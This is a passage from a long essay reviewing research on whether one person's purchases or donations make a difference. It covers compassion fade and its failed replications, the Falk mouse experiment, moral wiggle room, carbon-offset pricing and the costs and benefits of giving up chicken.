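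Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga note in *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (2014) that some people become more determined to help, not less, when others are out of reach. In *Pseudoinefficacy in voluntary resource allocation*, the final report on a project of more than 30 experiments, Västfjäll says that three things reduce discouragement about people who can't be helped: pointing out that the bad feelings are irrelevant to the decision, asking people to think about what is moral, and helping them to reason analytically. The report doesn't give the size of the reduction.

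### Chances too small to tell apart

A purchase may also seem to do nothing because its effect is unlikely. People are poor at telling small probabilities apart. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 2001 that people rated a chemical plant about equally risky whether they read that its chance of causing a death was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures. People distinguished between them only when given fairly detailed comparisons, such as with the risk of dying in a car accident.

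This finding isn't quite the same as rounding small chances to zero, because someone who can't tell three chances apart might find all of them alarming. According to Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, an account of how people make risky decisions, people sometimes ignore very unlikely events and sometimes give them too much weight, as many buyers of lottery tickets probably do.

A 1-in-25 chance of adding 25 birds has the same expected effect as a 1-in-1,000 chance of adding 1,000. A shopper who rounds the second chance to zero will think that purchase is harmless. But a shopper who pictures the thousand birds, and hardly notices the difference between the two chances, will think it's much worse than the first.

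### One child or eight

*Compassion fade* is the tendency to feel or give less as the number of people in need rises. It is a stronger claim than numbing, in which each additional victim merely adds less feeling than the one before. In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people would give more to a single identified child than to a group of eight. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more in response to one identified child than to statistics about millions. This preference for a particular person is called the *identifiable victim effect*.

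In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a Syrian child lying dead on a Turkish beach. According to Västfjäll, daily donations to a Swedish charity's appeal for Syrian refugees rose from 70,000 kronor to 4 million the day after the picture appeared, but later fell back to their old level. The photograph surely contributed to the rise, but it also brought intense news coverage of the whole refugee crisis, so this case can't show that one victim moves people more than many do.

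Controlled experiments have since cast doubt on the effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, found no difference between charity appeals featuring one victim and those featuring many. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. Their participants were no more willing to give to an identified victim than to an unidentified one, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. According to another FORRT entry, *Sympathy and callousness*, an attempt to repeat the 2007 study also found no effect.

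In a signed peer review, the psychologist Gilad Feldman, a co-author of both replications, cites a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects that found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. He also cites a reanalysis that reduced the correlation to 0.002 after allowing for researchers' tendency to publish positive results.

In 2011, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed that compassion fade occurs because people suppress their feelings for a large group when they expect helping to be costly. In their first experiment, 120 participants read about either one child or eight children in Darfur. Participants who expected to be asked for money felt more compassion for the one child than for the eight, while those who didn't expect a request felt more for the eight.

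In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,177 Americans. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the instructions mentioned a donation. The instructions didn't work very well, since most people who read nothing about donating expected a request anyway, and a third of those who read about it said they hadn't expected one. But the original pattern was also missing when the researchers grouped people by what they said they had expected.

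The team set out to challenge a rival explanation of compassion fade but failed to find the fade itself. Its members included Slovic and Västfjäll, who had done much to make the idea well known. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still argues that people value a life less when it is one of many in danger. The failed replications don't refute that. They compare one victim with several, or a named victim with an unnamed one, while the experiments on proportions keep the number of lives saved the same and vary how many other people are in danger.

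### From helping to harming

Someone who thinks of giving up chicken as a way to help animals is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments. The good feeling of sparing one bird may fade at the thought of the billions still on farms. The effect is less clear when people think of buying chicken as doing harm. Prospect theory implies that numbing applies to losses too, so one more death should seem less serious when thousands are dying anyway. But the experiments on camps and diseases tested only how people value saving lives.

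The findings about warm glow are harder to apply to consumption, because few people expect a glow from not hurting anyone. They may, however, expect to feel guilty if they hurt someone. Västfjäll and colleagues accept that guilt can lead people to give more, so a distressing picture of a chicken shed might discourage one shopper and motivate another.

The 13 experiments in *Does One Person Make a Difference?*, with 8,402 participants in total, come closer to everyday harms. In one example, people may think that cleaner air is worth the inconvenience if 10,000 commuters walk to work instead of driving, but not if only one does, even though the benefit and the inconvenience per person are the same. The paper calls this the "many-one effect" and traces it to something like judging by proportion. People can easily compare cleaner air with the pollution of a whole city, which makes one walker's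 contribution look tiny, but they have nothing similar to compare the inconvenience of a walk with.

The effect persisted when each additional person achieved less than the one before, which should have made a lone walker's effort seem more worthwhile than the average effort of 10,000 walkers. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) describes nine experiments on the same kind of judgment, with participants including children, elected policymakers, lawyers and judges. Participants were often judging what other people should do, so selfishness can't be the whole explanation. Lewis and colleagues conclude that even very altruistic people may add to collective problems because they underestimate what one person can do.

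Reminding people that they are part of a large group doesn't always discourage them. *Collective responsibility amplifies mitigation behaviors* (2016) describes three experiments on responsibility for climate change. Members of an environmental group who wrote about collective causes were willing to donate about 7% more of their possible winnings than a control group. In a smaller sample of the general public, donations were about 50% higher. Writing about one's own contribution to climate change made hardly any difference. The experiments measured donations, so they don't show whether anyone drove less afterward.

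### If a thousand people did it

When a contribution looks tiny beside the whole problem, one remedy is to describe what many such contributions would achieve. Camilleri and Larrick (2019) tested this in *The collective aggregation effect*, with six experiments on four kinds of helpful behavior. Quist gives an example in *Overcoming Pseudoinefficacy with the Collective Aggregation Effect*. Some participants read that one person watching 20% less television for a week would save $0.14 and keep 1.19 pounds of carbon dioxide out of the air. Others read that 1,000 people doing so would save $140 and keep out 1,190 pounds. The second message was more persuasive, although the effect per person was the same.

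Across the experiments, describing the total benefit of 1,000 people acting led to more helpful intentions and actions than describing the benefit of one person acting. It also produced stronger intentions than describing an equally large total added up over 1,000 days. Camilleri and Larrick think this is partly because people care less about benefits that take years to arrive. Participants also saw the action as more effective when the message described many people doing it. Social norms did not explain the result, which makes sense because participants read only what would happen if 1,000 people acted, not that anyone was doing so.

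This method corrects for the habit of comparing one person's effect with the whole problem, but it doesn't help people judge the size of that effect. Multiplying by 1,000 can also make a trivial act look important. According to the University of Geneva's *Why We Overestimate the Positive Impact of Our Actions on the Climate*, people already tend to overestimate the benefits of modest acts such as recycling and double-sided printing, and to underestimate those of giving up air travel or driving less.

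Messages that multiply different acts by the same number avoid this problem. If 1,000 people watched less television for a week, they would save about half a tonne of carbon dioxide. If each gave up one long flight instead, at 2 tonnes per passenger, they would save about 2,000 tonnes. One person would have to watch less television for about 71 years to save as much as they would by skipping one flight.

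## Do people behave worse when their effect is diluted or hidden?

In many experiments on small contributions, participants only say what they would do. Others use real money and real victims, and give participants a reason to think their own choice will change nothing.

### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered 252 people in Bonn, most of them students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants watched a video of mice dying in a cage that slowly filled with gas, and read that a mouse they saved would live for about two years in good conditions.

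Of the 124 people who chose alone, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 chose at the same time in groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. Anyone who accepted got €10 whatever the others did, but a single acceptance killed all eight mice. In these groups 58.6% accepted. At least one person in every group accepted, so all 128 mice died.

Participants learned only after the experiment that laboratories had bred these mice for research, had no use for them, and would normally have gassed them all. The experiment therefore killed no mouse that would otherwise have lived, and the people who refused the money when choosing alone saved 67. Nobody knew this while choosing, so it can't explain why the groups did worse. But more people might have taken the money if they had thought of refusing as rescuing a mouse rather than as sparing one that was otherwise safe.

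The difference between choosing alone and in a group is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a second experiment found a larger difference. In that experiment, people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When they chose alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, one selfish choice cancelled all eight donations. In these groups, 58.3% kept the money, and the charity received nothing from any group.

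### How expecting others to give in makes people give in

The group members in the mouse experiment also estimated the chance that the other seven had all refused, in which case their own choice decided the outcome. Those who gave lower estimates had taken the money more often (a correlation of −0.54).

Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Count €10 as one unit, let c be how bad a person thinks it is for the eight mice to die, in the same units, and let p be that person's chance of being pivotal. Then

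- taking the money is worth 1 − c, because the mice die for certain
- refusing is worth −(1 − p) × c, because the mice die unless everyone else refuses too

Taking the money is at least as good as refusing it whenever c ≤ 1/p, where p is the chance of being pivotal. Suppose someone would pay €50 to save the eight mice. That is five times the €10 on offer, so c is 5. If the decision were theirs alone, they would refuse the €10. In a group, they would refuse only if they thought their chance of being pivotal was more than 1 in 5.

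As people expect more of the others to give in, p falls and more people give in themselves. Falk and colleagues estimate from participants' choices and beliefs that 13.6% would refuse the money whatever they expected the others to do, and that only 8.9% would accept €10 to have eight mice killed if they were deciding alone. The table starts from that 8.9% and applies the estimates three times, each time assuming that people expect the share of acceptances in the previous row.

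| Share people expect to accept | Chance that all seven others refuse | €10 is enough for anyone who values the mice at less than | Share who then accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | 52% | €19 | 22% |
| 22% | 17.5% | €57 | 55% |
| 55% | 0.4% | about €2,600 | 86% |

By the last row, only the people who always refuse are still refusing. Falk and colleagues find that this is the only stable outcome for a group of eight. Only 58.6% of the real participants accepted, partly because they overestimated their chance of being pivotal. About half of them put it above 10%, but at that acceptance rate it was about 0.2%.

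So the groups' behavior is partly what consequentialist reasoning predicts. Giving up €10 saves one mouse when someone chooses alone, but when it buys a 0.2% chance of saving eight, it saves 0.017 of a mouse on average, or about €600 per mouse. Being less willing to save mice at sixty times the price isn't a bias. The same reasoning would make some people behave better in a group, because anyone who thinks they have more than a 1-in-8 chance of being pivotal can expect to save more than one mouse by refusing the money.

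Yet the result was bad by the participants' own standards. Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant minded the deaths of eight mice as much as losing €71, but nobody received more than €10 in exchange. The typical figure is nearer €40, because a few people who minded far more than the rest raised the average. The experiment reproduces Kagan's puzzle about consequentialism, except that many participants also misjudged their chances of making a difference.

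People who have just taken the money may find it comforting to think that the others did too, which could also explain the link between beliefs and choices. To check this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 observers with no stake in the donations to make the same estimate for the charity experiment. The observers' average estimate was close to the participants', which counts against widespread self-serving beliefs. It doesn't rule out that selfish people assumed everyone else was selfish and generous people assumed the opposite.

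A surprise second round of the charity experiment gives better evidence that beliefs matter. Before choosing again, group members learned whether anyone in their group had cancelled the donation, and someone always had. The share who chose selfishly then rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people who chose alone. Group members whose estimates of being pivotal had fallen more since the first round were more likely to choose selfishly in the second.

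Some people refused on principle. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of those who were certain that refusing would save nothing refused anyway. But in a version of the charity experiment where group members chose one after another, only eight of the 153 people who could see that somebody had already cancelled the donation turned down the €10. Many philosophers think that a person can have a reason to stay out of a wrong they can't prevent. If these participants thought so too, few of them acted on that reason when it meant giving up €10.

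"It won't make any difference" was a much better excuse in these groups than it is in a supermarket. One acceptance was enough to cause all the harm, and somebody else was nearly certain to accept. Each member was like a customer of Richard's T-shirt business who knows that sales are nowhere near the threshold. Someone who gives the same excuse for buying a chicken is probably mistaken about the facts.

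### Markets or repetition?

Falk and Szech had used the same mice in an experiment on markets, published in 2013. Its comparison group was also 124 people choosing alone, apparently the same ones, and 46% of them took €10. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and if they reached a deal, a mouse died. *Markets Make Us Less Moral* (Draxler, 2013) reports that 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. The figure was 76% when seven buyers and nine sellers could all trade with one another. When only a coupon was at stake instead of a mouse's life, sellers in the market behaved much like people choosing alone. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, perhaps because traders share the guilt, see others trading, and get absorbed in the bargaining.

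Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that the labels are the wrong way around, because choosing alone is more like shopping than bargaining is. Shoppers rarely bargain; they see a price and decide whether to accept it, as the people who chose alone did. They also point out that about the same share of mice died either way, 45.9% when people chose alone and 47.7% when pairs bargained.

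Falk and Szech had answered that fewer mice should have died in the market, because if 45.9% of people accept €10 or less, both members of a pair will do so only about 21% of the time. But a pair can make a deal even if one of them wants more than €10. A seller who would take €4 can trade with a buyer who insists on €15, because the two amounts total less than €20.

Breyer and Weimann's third objection is that too many things changed at once. People who chose alone made one choice, while the traders bargained in ten rounds, of which only one counted. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. Their participants in Zurich could get up to 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers donate 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share willing to cancel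 the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no clear difference, but repetition increased the share of people who accepted 10 francs or less. Part of that increase arises because the measure counts anyone who did so in even one of the ten rounds. If we use each person's median price instead, the shares for ten rounds are 57.1% and 56.6%, still well above 41%.

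About 40% of those who decided alone for ten rounds named the same price every time, and they were no more selfish than people who decided once. The whole increase in selfishness came from the others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that these people may have treated a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Each round also had only a 1-in-10 chance of counting, which may have made it feel less important, even though those odds reduced the expected payment and donation equally.

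If repetition is what matters, the finding is still relevant to shopping, because people buy food every week and can always tell themselves they will choose better next time.

### "Someone else will" and "it will go to waste"

Bartling and Özdemir (2023) conclude in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* that a clear social norm against an act may limit the influence of the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". In an earlier version of the study, they reported that participants used the excuse only when no norm classified the selfish act as immoral.

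Other evidence points the opposite way. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Andreas Ziegler and colleagues found that moral restraint collapsed in an experimental market where traders could use this excuse. The traders agreed there was a norm against using it, but used it anyway.

Danzer and Holzmann tested two excuses on 2,369 Germans, who made three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower emissions. For example, they could travel from Munich to Paris by plane for €85 or by train for €110. Some read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might, while others read that their seat might stay empty. The table gives the increase in the share choosing the higher-emission product, compared with people who read neither statement.

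| Higher-emission choice | "Someone else might buy it" | "It might go to waste" |
|---|---|---|
| Flight instead of train | 5.5 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary T-shirt instead of organic | 5.4 points | 11.5 points |
| Apples from New Zealand instead of Germany | No clear effect | 7.9 points |

These results are preliminary, and the 5.4-point result for the T-shirt may be due to chance. Another group read only the underlying facts, such as that both kinds of ticket were still available, and chose much as people who hadn't read them did. So the excuse, rather than the facts, apparently changed people's choices.

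The way Danzer and Holzmann rewarded choices makes this more surprising. Nobody traveled to Paris. Instead, the researchers selected a fifth of the participants and carried out one of each person's three choices. If that choice was the flight, the person received €25. If it was the train, it triggered a donation meant to prevent 156 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. No other traveler could replace that donation and no seat could go empty, so neither excuse applied to the choice's real effect. Participants may have answered as if the trip were real. Even so, a single sentence led many of them to give up a donation that depended only on them.

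### Costs spread over many people

In the group experiments, other people's choices could make a participant's own choice irrelevant. Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2017) removed that possibility in *One, Two, Many* by having one person decide how much of a good to provide, while between 1 and 32 others had to pay for it. The good benefited the decider, a poorer receiver, or both.

People provided less when there were four payers instead of one, but adding payers beyond four made no difference on average. In one game, each unit gave one point to the decider and one to the receiver, and took one point from every payer. With 32 payers, the average decider provided 5.6 units, which gave the decider and receiver 11.2 points in total and took 179.2 points from the payers.

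Each payer lost as much in a large group as in a small one for the same number of units. So the deciders were overlooking how many people they harmed, not harms too small to notice. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that people imagine one typical payer and judge the act by what happens to that person, because it is hard to put oneself in a whole group's position.

Selfishness doesn't fully explain the result. In *Us and Them* (2014), an earlier version with up to 40 payers, people neglected group size even when they gained nothing. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that about 65% of people are insensitive to group size in at least one type of situation. About a quarter of those who were most generous to the receiver with their own money also took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and widely spread.

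The researchers drew one decider at random from each group, so any one person's choice was less likely to count in a large group. That probably does not explain why people in large groups cared less. The earlier version also included games in which the decider gave up their own money and the payers lost nothing. In those games, people in large groups were no more generous than people in small ones, although their generosity was less likely to cost them anything.

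### Choosing not to know

People can also hide the effects of a choice from themselves. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published the standard experiment on this in 2007. They asked some participants to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

Other participants could still choose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but didn't know what the stranger would get. There was a 50% chance that the payments were as before, and a 50% chance that the stranger's were swapped, so that taking $6 also gave the stranger $5. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When the payments were as before, only 38% chose the equal split.

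Dana and colleagues called the opportunity for such excuses *moral wiggle room*. Many people who had seemed to care about fairness apparently cared more about not being openly unfair.

If a person doesn't click, taking the $6 does no harm in expectation, because the stranger gets $3 on average whichever option the person picks. The harm comes from not clicking, because someone who clicks and then picks whichever option gives the stranger $5 earns $5.50 on average, 50 cents less than by taking the $6 without looking, while the stranger gets $2 more on average. Similarly, a shopper who has avoided learning how farms treat chickens may honestly not know that a purchase does harm, but can still be at fault for not finding out.

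*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined experiments of this kind with a total of 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided information that was easy to get. People acted altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

Some people may stay ignorant because they click through quickly, not because they want an excuse. Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to learn the consequences were more generous than people who were given the information without asking. This suggests that the choice to learn or stay ignorant partly reflects how much people care. Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech found that some people will pay to stay ignorant, but the share who chose ignorance fell by about 50 percentage points when a small payment for staying ignorant became a small charge.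 A small incentive may therefore be enough to get many people who avoid the facts to learn them.

### Paying the same for ten times as much

If people buy greener products for their results, they should be willing to pay more for a product that prevents more harm. Rodemeier (2025), in *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, tested this with more than 250,000 customers of a German online supermarket. At checkout, they could pay 24 cents to offset 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the average emissions of a delivery, through a tree-planting project. Some customers were offered a lower price, and others were offered the chance to offset two or four times as much carbon dioxide for the same price.

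More customers bought the offset when it was cheaper, but not when it removed more carbon. Rodemeier concludes that they would pay for an offset but nothing extra for one that removed more carbon. When the shop told customers that it was covering the extra cost, demand rose by 11% when the offset removed twice as much carbon and by 22% when it removed four times as much. This implies that customers would pay about €16 per tonne. In a survey, customers of the same shop said they would pay an average of €238 per tonne.

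Warm glow is one explanation. Another is that people felt responsible for the emissions of their own delivery and had no particular wish to offset three more. That would be a reasonable view of their duties, though not a consequentialist one. The amounts were only a few cents, and Rodemeier cautions that people might pay more attention to the carbon if more money were involved.

*Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with higher stakes. Experienced investors chose between two funds that differed only in whether the investment also saved carbon dioxide, and the researchers made real €1,000 investments for ten of them. Investors would pay higher fees for the greener fund, but not significantly more if it saved 5 tonnes than if it saved half a tonne. 95% could recall the exact amount, so they hadn't missed it. They would also pay much more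 for a fund with better past returns, which suggests they weren't careless in general. A separate group of 125 wealthy investors who specialized in social and environmental impact was just as insensitive to the amount saved.

The amount saved mattered more when investors saw two green funds side by side. They would pay 28% more for the one that saved ten times as much. But when Heeb and colleagues cut both funds' savings to a tenth, investors would still pay almost the same as before. They seem to have judged the funds by which was greener rather than by how much good each did.

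In some other experiments, people paid in proportion to the good they achieved. In one, companies gave part of their profits to charity, so participants could compare the benefit directly with its cost. Heeb and colleagues think stating benefits in money makes people more likely to calculate. The amount of carbon sometimes affects what people will pay, too. Rodemeier cites a 2025 survey by Davide Pace and colleagues in which people would pay somewhat more to prevent more emissions, though the increase was far less than proportional.

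This insensitivity seems to conflict with the mouse experiment, where people responded strongly to their chance of making a difference. One possible explanation is that people care whether they have an effect but give little thought to its size. Such a person would give up €10 to save a mouse but nothing if the mouse would die anyway, yet would pay the same to prevent half a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions as to prevent five tonnes.

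Investors' reactions to expert opinion fit this idea. In *Beliefs about the Climate Impact* (2026), Heeb, Kölbel and others asked how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 investment in a typical green fund would offset. The median answer was 10% among private investors and 2% among academic experts, whose most common answer was zero. Investors who learned what the experts thought lowered their own estimates and were willing to pay less for the fund. They may have been reacting to the smaller number, or to learning that the fund might have no effect.

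## How should small harms be weighed against the effort of avoiding them?

An expected harm above zero gives a person some reason not to buy, but what they would lose by going without may outweigh it. The Oxford University Press blog post *Does it matter if what I do doesn’t make a difference?* distinguishes having a moral reason against an act from having an overall duty to avoid it. It argues that a flight may take someone to a relative in need, while meat gives most people only a taste they enjoy.

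Harm and cost are easiest to compare when they are in the same units. In Danzer and Holzmann's experiment, the train from Munich to Paris cost €25 more than the flight. If the train saves the 156 kilograms of carbon dioxide that they attached to that choice, then at $185 a tonne the flight does about $29 more harm, or roughly €25, which matches the difference in price. Whether the train is worth the extra money then depends on details such as whether the traveler likes trains, how much of the emissions saving the EU's cap cancels, and whether Broome is right that $185 is too low.

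### A chicken a week for a year

There is no agreed price for a chicken's suffering, so any calculation has to assume one. Suppose a shopper buys a chicken every week, and each dinner is worth $4 more to the shopper than the best vegetarian alternative, after allowing for price and effort. Giving up chicken for a year costs 52 × $4, or $208. The harm it avoids is

52 × (expected birds per purchase) × (value of sparing one bird)

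An expected effect of 0.75 is close to Norwood and Lusk's estimate, and 0.1 would suit a skeptic who thinks supply chains absorb most changes in demand. Each dollar value is the amount it would be worth paying, from an impartial point of view, to prevent one bird's 40 days on a factory farm.

| Expected effect per chicken | Birds spared in a year | Harm avoided at $2 a bird | At $10 a bird | At $50 a bird |
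|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2 | $10 | $52 | $260 |
| 0.25 | 13 | $26 | $130 | $650 |
| 0.75 | 39 | $78 | $390 | $1,950 |

For the shopper who values a bird at $2, the $208 cost is greater than the harm in every row, and for the one who values it at $50, the cost is smaller in every row. Only the shopper who values a bird at $10 needs to know how the market works, because the answer changes between 0.25 and 0.75.

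The break-even value of a bird is $4 divided by the expected effect, which gives $40, $16 and $5.33 for the three rows. Spread over 40 days, these come to $1, 40 cents and 13 cents a day. So someone who would pay more than a dollar a day to keep a chicken out of a factory farm should give up chicken even on the skeptic's figure.

Some ways of avoiding harm achieve much less for the money than others. *Why you shouldn't serve meat at your next catered event* gives prices from Ferguson's local grocery store, where ordinary ground beef cost $4.49 a pound and beef labeled "ethically sourced" cost $8.49. Giving up a pound of ordinary beef spares about 1/840 of a steer, so paying the extra $4 a pound comes to about $3,350 for each steer kept out of ordinary farming. Ferguson also warns that some of these labels mean only slight improvements.

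### Ordinary dinners and special ones

If all 52 dinners are alike, judging the whole year gives the same verdict as judging one purchase. Deciding once still has practical advantages. Sparing 39 birds is easier to picture than sparing three-quarters of one, and a standing rule saves working out the answer in the shop and leaves less room for excuses. When Bartling and colleagues had people choose ten times, many were generous in some rounds and selfish in others.

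But a yearly total can hide exceptions. Suppose 44 of the dinners are ordinary ones that the shopper would miss by only $2 each, and eight are special, such as a family roast, and worth $15 each. The total cost is still $208. If sparing a bird is worth $10:

- With an expected effect of 0.75, each chicken does $7.50 of harm. Giving up all 52 is worth $390 − $208, or $182 on balance. Giving up only the ordinary ones is worth $330 − $88, or $242.
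- With an expected effect of 0.25, each chicken does $2.50 of harm. The yearly totals favored buying, but giving up just the ordinary dinners is still worth $110 − $88, or $22.

Exceptions help only if the shopper is honest about which dinners are special. In the first case, each ordinary dinner the shopper treats as special loses $5.50. Eleven such mistakes a year outweigh the $60 advantage of making exceptions, so the strict rule does better.

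Some people will object to weighing the pleasure of a roast against cruelty at all. In a hypothetical case from an Oxford University Press post, a slaveholder flogs a slave to drink his tears, and the taste spreads until shops sell tears by the vial. According to the post, buying a vial doesn't become acceptable just because millions of customers make the effect of each purchase hard to trace. That seems right, and nobody would ask whether the customer enjoyed the tears enough to justify buying them. Whether the same applies to the roast depends on whether harming a chicken is wrong in the way that flogging a person is. That is a question about the moral status of animals, which the size of one purchase's effect can't settle.

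### Where does the list end?

If small harms count, then the harms from shoes, phones, hot baths and almost everything else count too. A hundred good habits that each take ten minutes a day would take nearly 17 hours. Tanyi's *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* describes a similar problem about charity. Someone can spend a pound on chocolate or give it to a charity that can use it to help save a child from a painful illness. The child obviously matters more, but a person who reasons this way about every spare pound will end up very poor.

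Weighing effort against harm somewhat shortens the list of harms a person must avoid, because each further sacrifice is harder to make. Someone may only have to give up television for the first ten minutes of effort, but lose sleep for the hundredth ten minutes. Tanyi explains that under consequentialism, people must continue until one more effort would burden them as much as it would benefit others, though most people think duty ends well before that.

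One answer is to limit the sacrifice that morality can require. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that people may give their own interests extra weight. If our shopper counts personal losses three times, giving up an ordinary dinner counts as a $6 loss. That is more than $2.50 of harm but less than $7.50, so the extra weight excuses ordinary dinners only if the expected effect is low. The extra weight is also easier to accept as a limit on the duty to help than as permission to harm, since few people think they may do $2 of damage to a neighbor's car to save themselves $1.

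The philosopher David Sobel raises a more general doubt about such limits. According to Tanyi, Sobel thinks the complaint about demandingness considers the burdens that morality requires people to bear, but ignores the burdens it allows to fall on others when it requires less. In the shopper's case, a less demanding morality leaves the burden on the chickens.

Liam Murphy thinks people really object to the unfairness of consequentialism, which requires them to do more whenever others do less. This is a good reason to limit how much one person must donate or campaign when hardly anyone else does. It is a weaker reason to limit what a shopper must give up, since someone who stops buying chicken isn't making up for anybody else's purchases.

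Oxford University Press' post suggests a duty to cut emissions, but not to zero, on the grounds that any single flight is harmless by itself and the harm comes only from the total. But travelers decide whether to fly in a world where other people emit too, and Bressler's estimates apply to that world. A better reason for stopping short of zero is that the last few cuts would burden people far more than the first.

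### One car or 77 compost heaps

People can also keep the list manageable by starting with the largest effects. *Quantifying the potential for climate change mitigation of consumption options* (Ivanova et al., 2020) reviewed estimates of the emissions people could save through 61 changes in consumption. Living without a car, switching to an electric one, and taking one fewer long return flight each saved a median of more than 1.7 tonnes a year. The median was 1.6 tonnes for renewable electricity and 0.8 for a vegan diet.

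Other popular habits cut emissions far less. The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organization, estimates in *19 Ways to Help the Climate, Ranked* that going vegan does 30 times as much for the climate as composting. WRI also estimates, in *Calculating the Biggest Climate Behavior Change Wins Doesn't Start with Individuals*, that one person giving up a car has the same effect as 77 people composting. If composting takes five minutes a day, matching one year without a car would take more than 2,300 hours of composting. Someone who finds the full list exhausting could make one or two of the largest changes and ignore most of the rest with a fairly clear conscience.

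People are bad at judging which changes have large effects. Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, studied 3,895 Americans and had a third of them guess how 21 actions rank by effectiveness. This group greatly overestimated recycling, which ranked second from the bottom. They underestimated not getting a dog, which ranked first, and skipping a transatlantic flight, which ranked second.

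Learning the true ranking made people more willing to commit to the effective actions, but most of that shift had faded a week later. Their willingness also depended much more on how easy an action seemed than on how effective they thought it was. The effort an action takes should matter, but it needs to be weighed against the harm the action avoids.

### One phone call to the caterer

Ferguson and his partner served no meat at their wedding, though nearly all of their roughly 140 guests ate meat. Nobody complained, and many guests apparently didn't notice. If the couple would otherwise have served chicken, and one bird feeds two or three people, they avoided buying about 56 chickens. If each chicken not bought spares 0.75 birds on average, this single decision spared an expected 42 birds, slightly more than our shopper spares in a year. If the average is only 0.1, it still spared an expected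 five or six.

Ferguson argues that people who order food for an organization should leave out meat, even if it is acceptable for individuals to eat it. A hundred people might struggle to choose a meatless meal three times each, but a planner can order all 300 with one phone call. The guests don't have to learn recipes or read labels. Ferguson answers the objection that organizers shouldn't choose for others by saying that every menu leaves out nearly all the food in the world. This is a fair reply about freedom of choice, but some guests will still resent a menu meant to change their habits.

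A default can achieve much of this without removing the choice. New York City's public hospitals made plant-based meals the default for inpatients but still serve meat on request. WRI reports that the hospitals have served more than 2.8 million of these meals since March 2022. Food-related emissions fell by 36%, and each meal cost 59 cents less.

WRI also says that individual efforts achieve only about 10% of their potential without changes to the wider system. The working paper *The Effective Impact of Behavioral Shifts in Energy, Transport, and Food* explains that this figure describes programs that try to change individuals' behavior. These programs fall short largely because most people lack a good bus service or can't afford solar panels. Someone who does give up a car achieves the full reduction in emissions, so the figure doesn't mean that nine-tenths of a person's effort is wasted.

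Political action is harder to compare. WRI counts voting and joining campaigns among the most effective things a person can do, but Goldwert and colleagues found no robust estimates of how much one participant reduces emissions. For a vote, Ord's minimum gives a rough estimate. Suppose a million people vote on a measure that would improve the lives of 10 million hens, and the contest is evenly balanced. By that minimum, one vote is worth improving the lives of at least ten hens, which is a lot for an hour's effort.

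But such measures rarely reach a ballot. Ferguson thinks large reforms are unlikely soon in the United States, where agribusiness spent more than $177 million on lobbying in 2023 and few voters are vegetarians. He adds that it would be odd for people to join a mass movement against factory farming while still eating its products.

### Do private efforts weaken support for public policy?

If recycling or eating less meat makes people feel they have done enough, the resulting loss of political support could do more harm than their private efforts prevent. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on a related worry. They asked participants about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and about a "nudge" that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option,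 but 55% did when they could also choose the nudge.

A nudge about retirement savings had no such effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the green nudge first also reduced support for the tax among graduates of a public policy school, from 76% to 59%. But in another experiment, telling participants how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax from 60% to 72%, apparently because they had seen the nudge as a cheap substitute.

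Those experiments compared two policies. Seth Werfel tested private action more directly, as Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* describes. Japanese participants who ticked off the energy-saving steps they already took became less supportive of a higher carbon tax. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result from a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who first read about the importance of individual action were less supportive of climate policy for farming.

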